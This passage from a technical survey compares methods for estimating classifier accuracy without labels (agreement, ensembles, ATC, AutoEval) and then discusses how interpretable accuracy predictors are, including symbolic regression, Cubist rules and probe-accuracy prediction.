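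The method turns agreement and the constraints into weighted rules, then finds the error rates and labels that violate the rules least. The team tested it on about 554,000 phrases with six classifiers. With seven mutually exclusive categories, its estimates were off by about 2.5 percentage points per classifier, if the published figure is a sum over the six, as the paper's definition implies. Estimates that treated the majority vote as the truth were off by about 4 points. With 11 categories and a richer set of constraints, the method was off by about 3 points and the majority vote by about 5. Constraints help, but a majority vote already gave fairly good estimates on this task.

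### When networks disagree

A simpler approach for neural networks is to train the same architecture twice from different random starting weights and use the share of inputs on which the two networks disagree as an estimate of their error rate. This would fail for an ordinary linear probe. Its training problem is convex, so two runs on the same embeddings end with nearly the same weights and would agree on almost every input, even if the probe were often wrong. The probes would have to differ in some other way, such as being trained on separate examples.

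The theory behind the approach requires the networks' average confidence in each class to match how often they are right. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that this condition failed badly on two shifted image collections, ImageNet-R and RxRx1. Agreement still had a rank correlation with performance of 0.93 on ImageNet-R and 0.98 on RxRx1, where the condition failed more severely. Agreement may therefore work for reasons that the theory doesn't cover. The estimated accuracies could also be wrong even when the rank correlation is high.

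Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, train a group of networks specifically to find another network's mistakes:

1. Train the group on the original labelled data, with access to the unlabelled test inputs.
2. Flag every test input on which most of the group disagrees with the network under evaluation.
3. Give the flagged inputs provisional labels that differ from that network's predictions, and train a new group with these included.
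4. Repeat the process. The estimated accuracy is the share of test inputs that remain unflagged.

The method doesn't require the group to correctly label every image that the network under evaluation gets wrong. If the group's members give many different answers to an unfamiliar image, they also disagree with the network. But if they repeat the network's mistakes, the accuracy estimate is too high. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of the method on 59 tasks. On wildlife camera photographs, one version reduced the estimation error by at least 70% compared with earlier methods.

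### When confidence keeps its meaning

A softmax classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the class it predicts. The classifier is calibrated if it is right on 80% of the examples to which it gives 80% confidence, and likewise at every other confidence level. Its average confidence then equals its accuracy.

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) makes a weaker assumption, that the relation between confidence and accuracy stays the same under the shift. It chooses a threshold so that the share of validation examples with higher confidence equals the validation accuracy. If the validation accuracy is 80%, then 80% of the validation examples exceed the threshold. If only 65% of the new examples exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 65%.

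A linear classifier can violate this assumption without making any more mistakes. Suppose a classifier has two classes and no offsets, and every new embedding is twice as long as before. All its scores double and its predictions stay the same. But if an example's two scores differed by 1, they now differ by 2, and the classifier's confidence rises from 73% to 88%. Confidence exceeds the threshold on more examples, so the estimated accuracy rises even though the true accuracy hasn't changed. Scaling embeddings to length one, as Risser-Maroix and Chamand did, prevents this error.

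In the two-class tests by Volpi and colleagues, ATC's error grew as the class frequencies moved further from those in the training data, while the errors of LEAP and DoC stayed fairly stable. DoC uses confidence scores, as ATC does, so using them doesn't by itself make a method sensitive to this shift.

Other methods compare the predictions with reference class frequencies. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tests one called POT, which takes its reference frequencies from the training data instead of the detector's own predictions. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the detector's true error rate, and they were less sensitive to changes in the predicted labels than those of the method it was compared with. Training frequencies are a reasonable reference only if the true class frequencies stay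 close to them. Volpi and colleagues criticise a related method for this reason and replaced its reference with estimated frequencies in their own tests.

### When the shift resembles earlier ones

If we know what kinds of shift to expect, we can create many examples of them and measure how much each affects accuracy. Deng and Zheng's system, AutoEval, does this by building a meta-dataset in which each row is an altered copy of one labelled image collection, called the seed. The seed comes from the same source as the training images but doesn't overlap with them.

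To make a copy of the seed dataset, AutoEval cuts out the object in each image and places it on a patch from a randomly chosen photograph. It then changes three of six properties, which are contrast, rotation, colour, brightness, sharpness and position. The objects keep their labels, so the classifier's accuracy can be measured on every copy. For digits, Deng and Zheng used the MNIST test set as the seed and a small network trained on MNIST as the classifier. For photographs of 12 kinds of object, they made 1,600 copies of a seed from the COCO collection and used a 50-layer ResNet.

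They measured each shift by the Fréchet distance between the embeddings of the training images and those of the copy. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings and Σ₁ and Σ₂ the covariances, the distance is

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2) )

where Tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Moving a feature's mean from 0 to 3 and its standard deviation from 1 to 2 gives a distance of 9 + 1 = 10. Across the altered copies, the Spearman correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.91 for both digits and photographs.

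The simpler predictor is a straight line fitted to distance and accuracy. The other is a neural network that also receives the average embedding and a compressed version of the covariance, which makes it harder to interpret. Deng and Zheng tested both on real image collections, along with a basic confidence method that counts the images on which the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7.

| Test collection | True accuracy | Confidence above 0.7 | Straight line | Neural network |
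|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (digits) | 25.5% | 10.1% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| USPS (digits) | 64.1% | 43.6% | 50.1% | 64.1% |
| Pascal (photographs) | 86.1% | 88.3% | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| Caltech (photographs) | 93.4% | 93.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 88.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 91.8% |

The neural network's typical error was 1.5 percentage points on digits and 3.0 on photographs. The straight line's errors were 9.9 and 8.6. The confidence method failed on digits, with an error of 18.1 points, but had the smallest error on photographs, at 1.5. Its error on photographs depended on the threshold, and rose to 7.0 points with a threshold of 0.9.

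Distance alone predicts accuracy poorly on Caltech. Its photographs have plain backgrounds and prominent objects, so they are easy to classify but very different from the cluttered COCO images. The straight line predicts lower accuracy at larger distances, so it gives 80% for Caltech instead of the actual 93%. The Fréchet distance includes changes in every direction of the embeddings, but only some of those directions affect the classifier's decisions. Total within-class variance had a similar flaw as a predictor of accuracy.

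The three photograph collections provide little evidence that the neural network can tell easy data from hard data, because the classifier's accuracy is so similar on all three. Guessing the average of 89.5% each time would also give a typical error of 3.0 points. In a more informative test, Deng and Zheng altered the three collections in ways they had not used to build the meta-dataset, such as shearing the images or blanking out parts of them. Across the nine collections, including the originals, true accuracy ranged from 73% to 93%. The neural network's predictions had an r² of about 0.81, while the straight line's r² was about −0.2, worse than always guessing the average. Deng and Zheng write that the neural network had the smaller error on all nine collections, but their published figures show this for seven.

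The neural network needed many large altered copies to learn from, whereas 50 copies were enough for the straight line. Neither is reliable for shifts outside the meta-dataset, such as a collection made up entirely of ambiguous images or images designed to fool the classifier. Deng and Zheng suggest first checking whether the new data resemble anything in the meta-dataset and giving no estimate if they don't.

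AutoEval also needs a new meta-dataset for every classifier, because the accuracies in it are measured on one particular network. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) tries to avoid this by training an evaluator that works for unseen classifiers. The evaluator's input is the difference between the new classifier's statistics on its own training data and on the unlabelled data. This method requires the relation between those statistics and accuracy to hold across classifiers, in addition to the assumption about the shift.

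### How many labels would do the same job?

Labelling a random sample of the new data avoids all these assumptions. According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), the number of fresh labels needed to estimate a score to within α grows in proportion to 1/α², whatever the data distribution. By a standard bound, about 740 labels are always enough to estimate accuracy to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the accuracy is near 80%, about 250 are enough.

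A label-free estimate can be judged by how many randomly chosen labelled examples would give about the same error. AutoEval's typical error of 3.0 points on photographs is about the same as the error from labelling 100 random images and counting the correct predictions. On digits, its error of 1.5 points corresponds to roughly 1,000 labels, although that figure comes from only two test collections. Label-free methods are therefore most valuable when labels are very expensive or arrive too late, or when the data change so often that each new batch would need its own labelled sample.

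Even a small labeled sample can test an estimate. In the example of the milder disease, the label-shift calculation gave an accuracy of 84%, but the true accuracy was 75%. Checking the classifier against the diagnoses of 100 random patients would typically give a figure within about 4 points of 75%, which would often be enough to cast doubt on the estimate.

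## Why are accurate predictors hard to interpret, and what does clarity cost?

Accurate predictors are often hard to interpret because they combine many overlapping statistics, so very different formulas can fit the same accuracies. A predictor can be made clear without losing much accuracy. On the 264 sets of image embeddings, an ordinary linear regression beat a random forest once Risser-Maroix and Chamand replaced the statistics with their logarithms. But even an easy-to-read predictor may be wrong about how accuracy would change if the data changed.

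### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A predictor is readable if a person can follow its calculation from the inputs to the estimate. It is meaningful if each of its terms measures a property with a known interpretation, such as the spread of a class. It is causal if changing one of those properties changes accuracy by the predicted amount. A predictor can have one of these qualities without the others.

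| Predictor | Readable | Meaningful | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(Δ/2) for two Gaussian classes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its assumptions hold |
| Geometric formula with 20 rivals per class | With effort | Yes | Partly: rotating the spread removed the errors |
| Short formula from symbolic regression | Yes | Yes | Doubtful: whitening and centring change its estimate drastically |
| Boosted trees on 56 weight statistics | No | Mostly | No: shuffling the weights leaves the estimate unchanged |
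| Forecasts from SANE's compressed weights | No | No | Unknown |

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* divides readable models into three kinds. A person can work through a small decision tree or a formula as a whole. A linear regression may be too long for that, but each weight makes sense separately. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, only the procedure is easy to understand. The paper finds no objective way to compare interpretability across different kinds of model, so it compares only models of the same kind, by counting the weights in a linear model or the nodes in a tree. These counts measure only readability, so a very short formula can still contain a meaningless term or get an effect backwards.

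### Many branches and exact thresholds

The random forest that Risser-Maroix and Chamand fitted to the image embeddings had ten trees. A random resample of the 198 training rows contains about 125 different rows, so a fully grown tree would have up to about 125 leaves. The forest could have over 1,000 paths from the statistics to an estimate, which is too many for anyone to keep track of, even though each path is easy to follow.

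This flexibility did not help here, since the forest was no more accurate than the short formula. It can matter a lot for other predictions. For example, boosted trees were far more accurate than a weighted sum when both used the weight statistics of small networks.

Rules with exact thresholds can be just as hard to interpret. Cubist, a rule-finding program, produced ten rules for the image embeddings. One applies only when five conditions hold, including that keeping 99% of the variance takes more than 93.16406% of the dimensions and that the test set has more than 1,880 images but no more than 4,384. The rule then starts from 5.4992777 and adds or subtracts weighted values of ten statistics.

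A person could work out this estimate by hand, but it makes little sense as an explanation. The rule predicts accuracy 0.8 percentage points higher for 1,000 more test images, although testing a classifier on more images doesn't make it better. Each dataset has a fixed number of test images, so the conditions on test-set size select particular datasets. The lower limit of 1,880 is exactly the size of the standard test set of DTD, a texture dataset, and excludes it from the rule.

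Test-set size is a confound here. It helps predict accuracy because it identifies the dataset, not because it affects the classifier. A forest could use the same shortcut without anyone noticing, but readers can see it in the printed rule. A readable predictor is therefore useful for finding mistakes even when it explains nothing.

Risser-Maroix and Chamand also point out that earlier researchers did not focus on interpretability. This only partly explains why accurate predictors are hard to interpret, because Unterthiner and colleagues looked for simple rules without success, and Deng and Zheng's straight-line fit was less accurate than their neural network.

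### Different formulas with similar accuracy

When statistics rise and fall together, we cannot tell from the data how much each contributes to the prediction. Suppose one statistic is always twice another, so x₂ = 2x₁. The formulas x₁, x₂/2 and x₂ − x₁ then give identical predictions, although their weights on x₁ are 1, 0 and −1. Such exact dependence is rare in real statistics, but one example is the total variance T, which is the sum of the between-class variance B and the within-class variance W.

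The image embeddings provide a striking example. Risser-Maroix and Chamand used a genetic algorithm to find the best unweighted sum of logarithms, and it chose

ln B + ln S + ln d − ln F − ln W − ln K − ln P

where d is the number of features, F the feature correlation, P the correlation between class means, K the average kurtosis and S the average Shapiro–Wilk value. Its r² was 0.925, compared with 0.932 for the short formula.

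This sum doesn't include the number of classes. If the number of classes fell from 1,000 to 100 and the other statistics stayed the same, the short formula's estimate would rise by 28 percentage points and the sum's would not change. Doubling the number of features would raise the sum's estimate but not the short formula's. At least one of the two estimates must be wrong in each case, and the difference in r² is far too small to show which.

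The estimate from the Cubist rule above rises with F, while the estimates from both formulas fall. They can differ because a weight describes a statistic's effect only when the other statistics in the same formula stay fixed, and the rule has different statistics to hold fixed. Risser-Maroix and Chamand prefer the short formula because it uses fewer variables, which is a good reason to use it but not evidence that its variables cause the differences in accuracy.

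Physics formulas make this problem easier to see because the right answer is known. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*, tested programs that learn from many synthetic formulas and then propose one for new data. The force on a charge q in an electric field E is q·E. For data outside the range of its earlier training, one program proposed

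1.02·q·E + 0.014·q − 0.039·E

This formula is fairly accurate near the data used to fit it, but the term 0.014·q implies a force on a charge even when there is no field. Voigt and colleagues report that this program recovered only 1.59% of the true formulas in a standard benchmark. Another program of the same type recovered 31% when the data came from the range it had been trained on. Even the best search-based programs recovered at most 50%, and gplearn, which found the short formula, is also search-based. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a formula has the right form.

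### What did clarity cost on the image embeddings?

Risser-Maroix and Chamand fitted several kinds of predictor to the same 198 rows and tested them on the same 66. Their comparison is the most direct measure of how much predictive accuracy is lost by choosing a predictor that is easier to interpret. The table gives the r² on the test rows. For the logarithmic versions, "all the statistics" means 17 of the 19, because the other two have negative values.

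| Predictor | Original statistics | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted sum | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Linear regression, five statistics | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Linear regression, all statistics | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree | 0.89 | Not tested |
| Random forest | 0.92 | Not tested |
| Cubist rules | 0.93 (ten rules) | 0.95 (six rules) |
| Short formula, five statistics | 0.93 | Contains its own logarithm |

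Most of the apparent trade-off between clarity and accuracy came from a poor choice of scale. With the original statistics, the linear regression has an r² of 0.80 and the more flexible forest has 0.92. With the logarithms of those statistics, the linear regression reaches 0.96 and beats the forest.

The number of classes, which ranges from 10 to 1,854, shows why the scale matters so much. In a regression on the original numbers, going from 10 classes to 100 has the same effect as going from 1,000 to 1,090. With logarithms, going from 10 to 100 has the same effect as going from 100 to 1,000, which is closer to how difficulty grows. Logarithms also turn division into subtraction, so a linear regression can use a ratio such as B/T, which it cannot compute from B and T directly.

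Taking logarithms mainly helps the linear methods, because trees only compare statistics with thresholds, and logarithms don't change the order of the values.

Predicting accuracy requires a nonlinear combination of a few variables, but Risser-Maroix and Chamand's results show that a weighted sum of logarithms is enough. They concluded from the gap between 0.80 and 0.93 that the combination had to be complex as well as nonlinear.

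Using fewer statistics more clearly increases prediction error. Cutting the 17 logged statistics to five lowered the linear regression's r² from 0.96 to 0.92. If accuracies had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the typical error would rise from about 6 points to about 8.5. The 17-statistic regression is still readable, but its weights are hard to interpret because so many of its statistics overlap.

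With only 66 test rows, small differences in the table could be due to chance. If the rows were independent and the predictors' errors unrelated, one predictor's total squared error would have to be about 1.6 times another's to be distinguishable from chance. The forest's total is 1.1 times the short formula's, so the two are about equally accurate. The short formula's total is about 1.6 times that of the regression on 17 logarithms, a borderline difference. Only the unweighted sum and the linear regressions on the original statistics are clearly worse than the short formula.

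But the rows are not independent, because they come from just 12 datasets and 22 networks, so even the borderline cases are uncertain. The short formula also had an advantage because Risser-Maroix and Chamand chose it by its test score. The comparison is good evidence that clarity made predictions only slightly worse on these embeddings, but it is too small to rank the best predictors.

### Can a short formula overfit?

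Symbolic regression tries so many formulas that some will fit the training rows by luck, even if every formula is short. Nomura, Hamano and Ono (2026), in *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming*, prove an upper limit on how much a formula's expected error on new data can exceed its training error. With high probability,

excess error ≤ c₁·R·G·√(s/m) + c₂·b·√(ln N / m) + a term for the chosen confidence level

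Here m is the number of training rows, s is the maximum number of elements in a formula, N is the number of possible formula structures, b is the largest possible prediction, and c₁ and c₂ are fixed numbers. R limits the size of the constants fitted inside a formula, and G measures how strongly the formula's predictions respond to those constants.

The limit's first term is the penalty for fitting constants. It is large for expressions such as exp(exp(c·x)), where a tiny change in c can change the result enormously. It should be small for the short formula, because gplearn doesn't fit constants, and Risser-Maroix and Chamand added only a slope and an offset afterwards. Nomura and colleagues suggest that this kind of rescaling helps because it confines fitting to a few well-behaved numbers.

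Choosing a structure requires a much larger allowance for error. The short formula's arrangement of five statistics and six operations can take about 5.7 billion forms, a number whose natural logarithm is 22.5. With 198 training rows, the allowance is √(22.5/198), or 0.34, which guarantees little because errors in this theory range from 0 to 1. The real search also covered many other arrangements. Nomura and colleagues acknowledge that their limit describes the worst case and may be much too cautious.

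The theory is more useful for comparing search methods. It supports length penalties like gplearn's, because ln N grows roughly in proportion to the size of the formulas. Limiting how deeply operations can be nested also helps. Each extra element multiplies the number of possible tree shapes by about 4 without a depth limit, but by about 3.25 with a limit of five levels, which is just enough for the short formula.

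The proof assumes that the rows are independent and come from the same source as future data. Adding more networks for the same 12 datasets would increase m and tighten the calculated limit, but it would add little evidence about new datasets. The theory also gives no guarantee for text embeddings, where the image formula did much worse.

### A black box with meaningful inputs

A recent predictor of probe accuracy uses meaningful statistics, but the way it combines them is hard to interpret. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes at the layers of two small language models to recognise toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness. For each prompt, they built a graph of the model's internal features that contributed to the probe's score, with links showing how strongly one feature influenced another.

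Palit and colleagues then computed 35 statistics per graph, such as its density and how much a few features dominate. They averaged these over 100 prompts to get one row of data for each combination of concept and layer. The table shows how well three predictors estimated probe accuracy in the larger model, Gemma-2-2B. For the last column, they first subtracted each concept's average accuracy.

| Predictor | r² | r², concept averages removed |
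|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy at that layer | −0.20 | 0.24 |
| Ridge regression on graph statistics | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Boosted trees on graph statistics | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The boosted trees, a set of 200 small decision trees, clearly beat the linear method. But the gap shrinks from 0.51 to 0.20 when the concept averages are removed, so a large part of the trees' advantage came from handling differences between concepts. Logarithms would also be worth trying here, because several of the statistics are counts or maximum values.

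To guard against a misleading result, Palit and colleagues shuffled the accuracies 200 times, and no shuffle produced a correlation close to the real one. They also used cross-validation that kept all the rows for a given concept and layer together, so no group appeared in both training and test data. After averaging, though, each group is a single row, so this grouping does no more than an ordinary random split.

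Information can still leak between neighbouring layers. From the middle layers onwards, the graphs of adjacent layers overlap by about 90%. If probe accuracy also changes gradually from layer to layer, a predictor can estimate the accuracy at layer 15 from the rows for layers 14 and 16. Shuffling the accuracies doesn't test for this, because it also removes the similarity between neighbouring layers' accuracies.

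Leaving out a whole concept is a stricter test. In the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, the rank correlation on the omitted concept ranged from −0.74 to 0.48. In Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning. The graph statistics may carry over to new concepts in some language models, but two models and four concepts are too few to tell when.

This predictor still requires training a probe. Palit and colleagues suggest that graph structure could be a "probe-free indicator" of how well a layer represents a concept, but each graph traces influences on a probe's direction, which comes from labelled examples. The graph analysis also took five hours, compared with three for training the probes.

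Their strongest causal evidence concerns individual features. When they removed the features that contributed only to the toxicity probe, its average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3 and the model's next word never changed. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word always changed that word but left the score almost the same. These results show which features affect a probe's score on a given prompt, but not that a denser graph would make the probe more accurate.

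### Interpretable models or explained black boxes?

Researchers disagree about whether to build clear models or to explain opaque ones afterwards. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) presents the conventional view that more accurate models tend to be less interpretable, because simple models do worse on complex tasks. On this view, it makes sense to use the most accurate model and add an explanation. *Improving Explanations* (2026) notes that such explanations don't reduce accuracy, but that some describe a simpler stand-in model and may misrepresent the original.

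Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that are interpretable from the start, particularly in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. The argument is strongest where interpretable models are just as accurate. This is plausibly common, because a dataset often allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy (the Rashomon effect), and some of them may be simple.

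*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes how a researcher named Hoadley made credit-scoring models more complex in many ways and saw no improvement. Additive models, which add up one curve per feature, did better than black boxes, possibly because their faults were easier to find and correct. The image embeddings fit this pattern, since the short formula, the sum of seven logarithms and the forest were about equally accurate. But when different models are about equally accurate, a simple one may be only one of several conflicting explanations.

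Broader comparisons usually find that interpretable models are only slightly less accurate. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks that found such a small gap, and another study that found no direct trade-off. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* also reports that methods that search for especially compact models take much longer to train.

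In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) compared models on 13 real datasets by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

| Predictor | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Additive model built from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

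The black boxes were slightly more accurate than the interpretable models. SHAP splits each of a black box's predictions into contributions from the individual features. Adding up the typical contributions gave a predictor about as accurate as an additive model fitted directly to the data, so training a black box and then explaining it had no advantage for prediction over fitting an interpretable model. This predictor was also an incomplete account of the black boxes, reproducing only about 80% of the variance in their outputs.

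Explanations can be less reliable when features depend on each other. A partial dependence plot sets one feature to a chosen value in every row and records the average prediction. Selbæk and Hammer prove that adding up these plots gives the best additive summary of a model if the features are independent. In simulated data with a correlation of 0.85 between features, the sum of the plots matched a neural network's predictions with an r² of only 0.54, but matched those of boosted trees with an r² of 0.89.

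Accuracy predictors are hard to explain when their inputs are closely related, as they often are. For example, a plot of predicted accuracy against the between-class variance B would raise B while keeping the total variance T fixed, so B would exceed T in some rows. That part of the curve would show how the predictor behaves on inputs that no real embeddings could produce. Replacing B and T with the ratio B/T before fitting avoids these combinations and makes the predictor easier to read.
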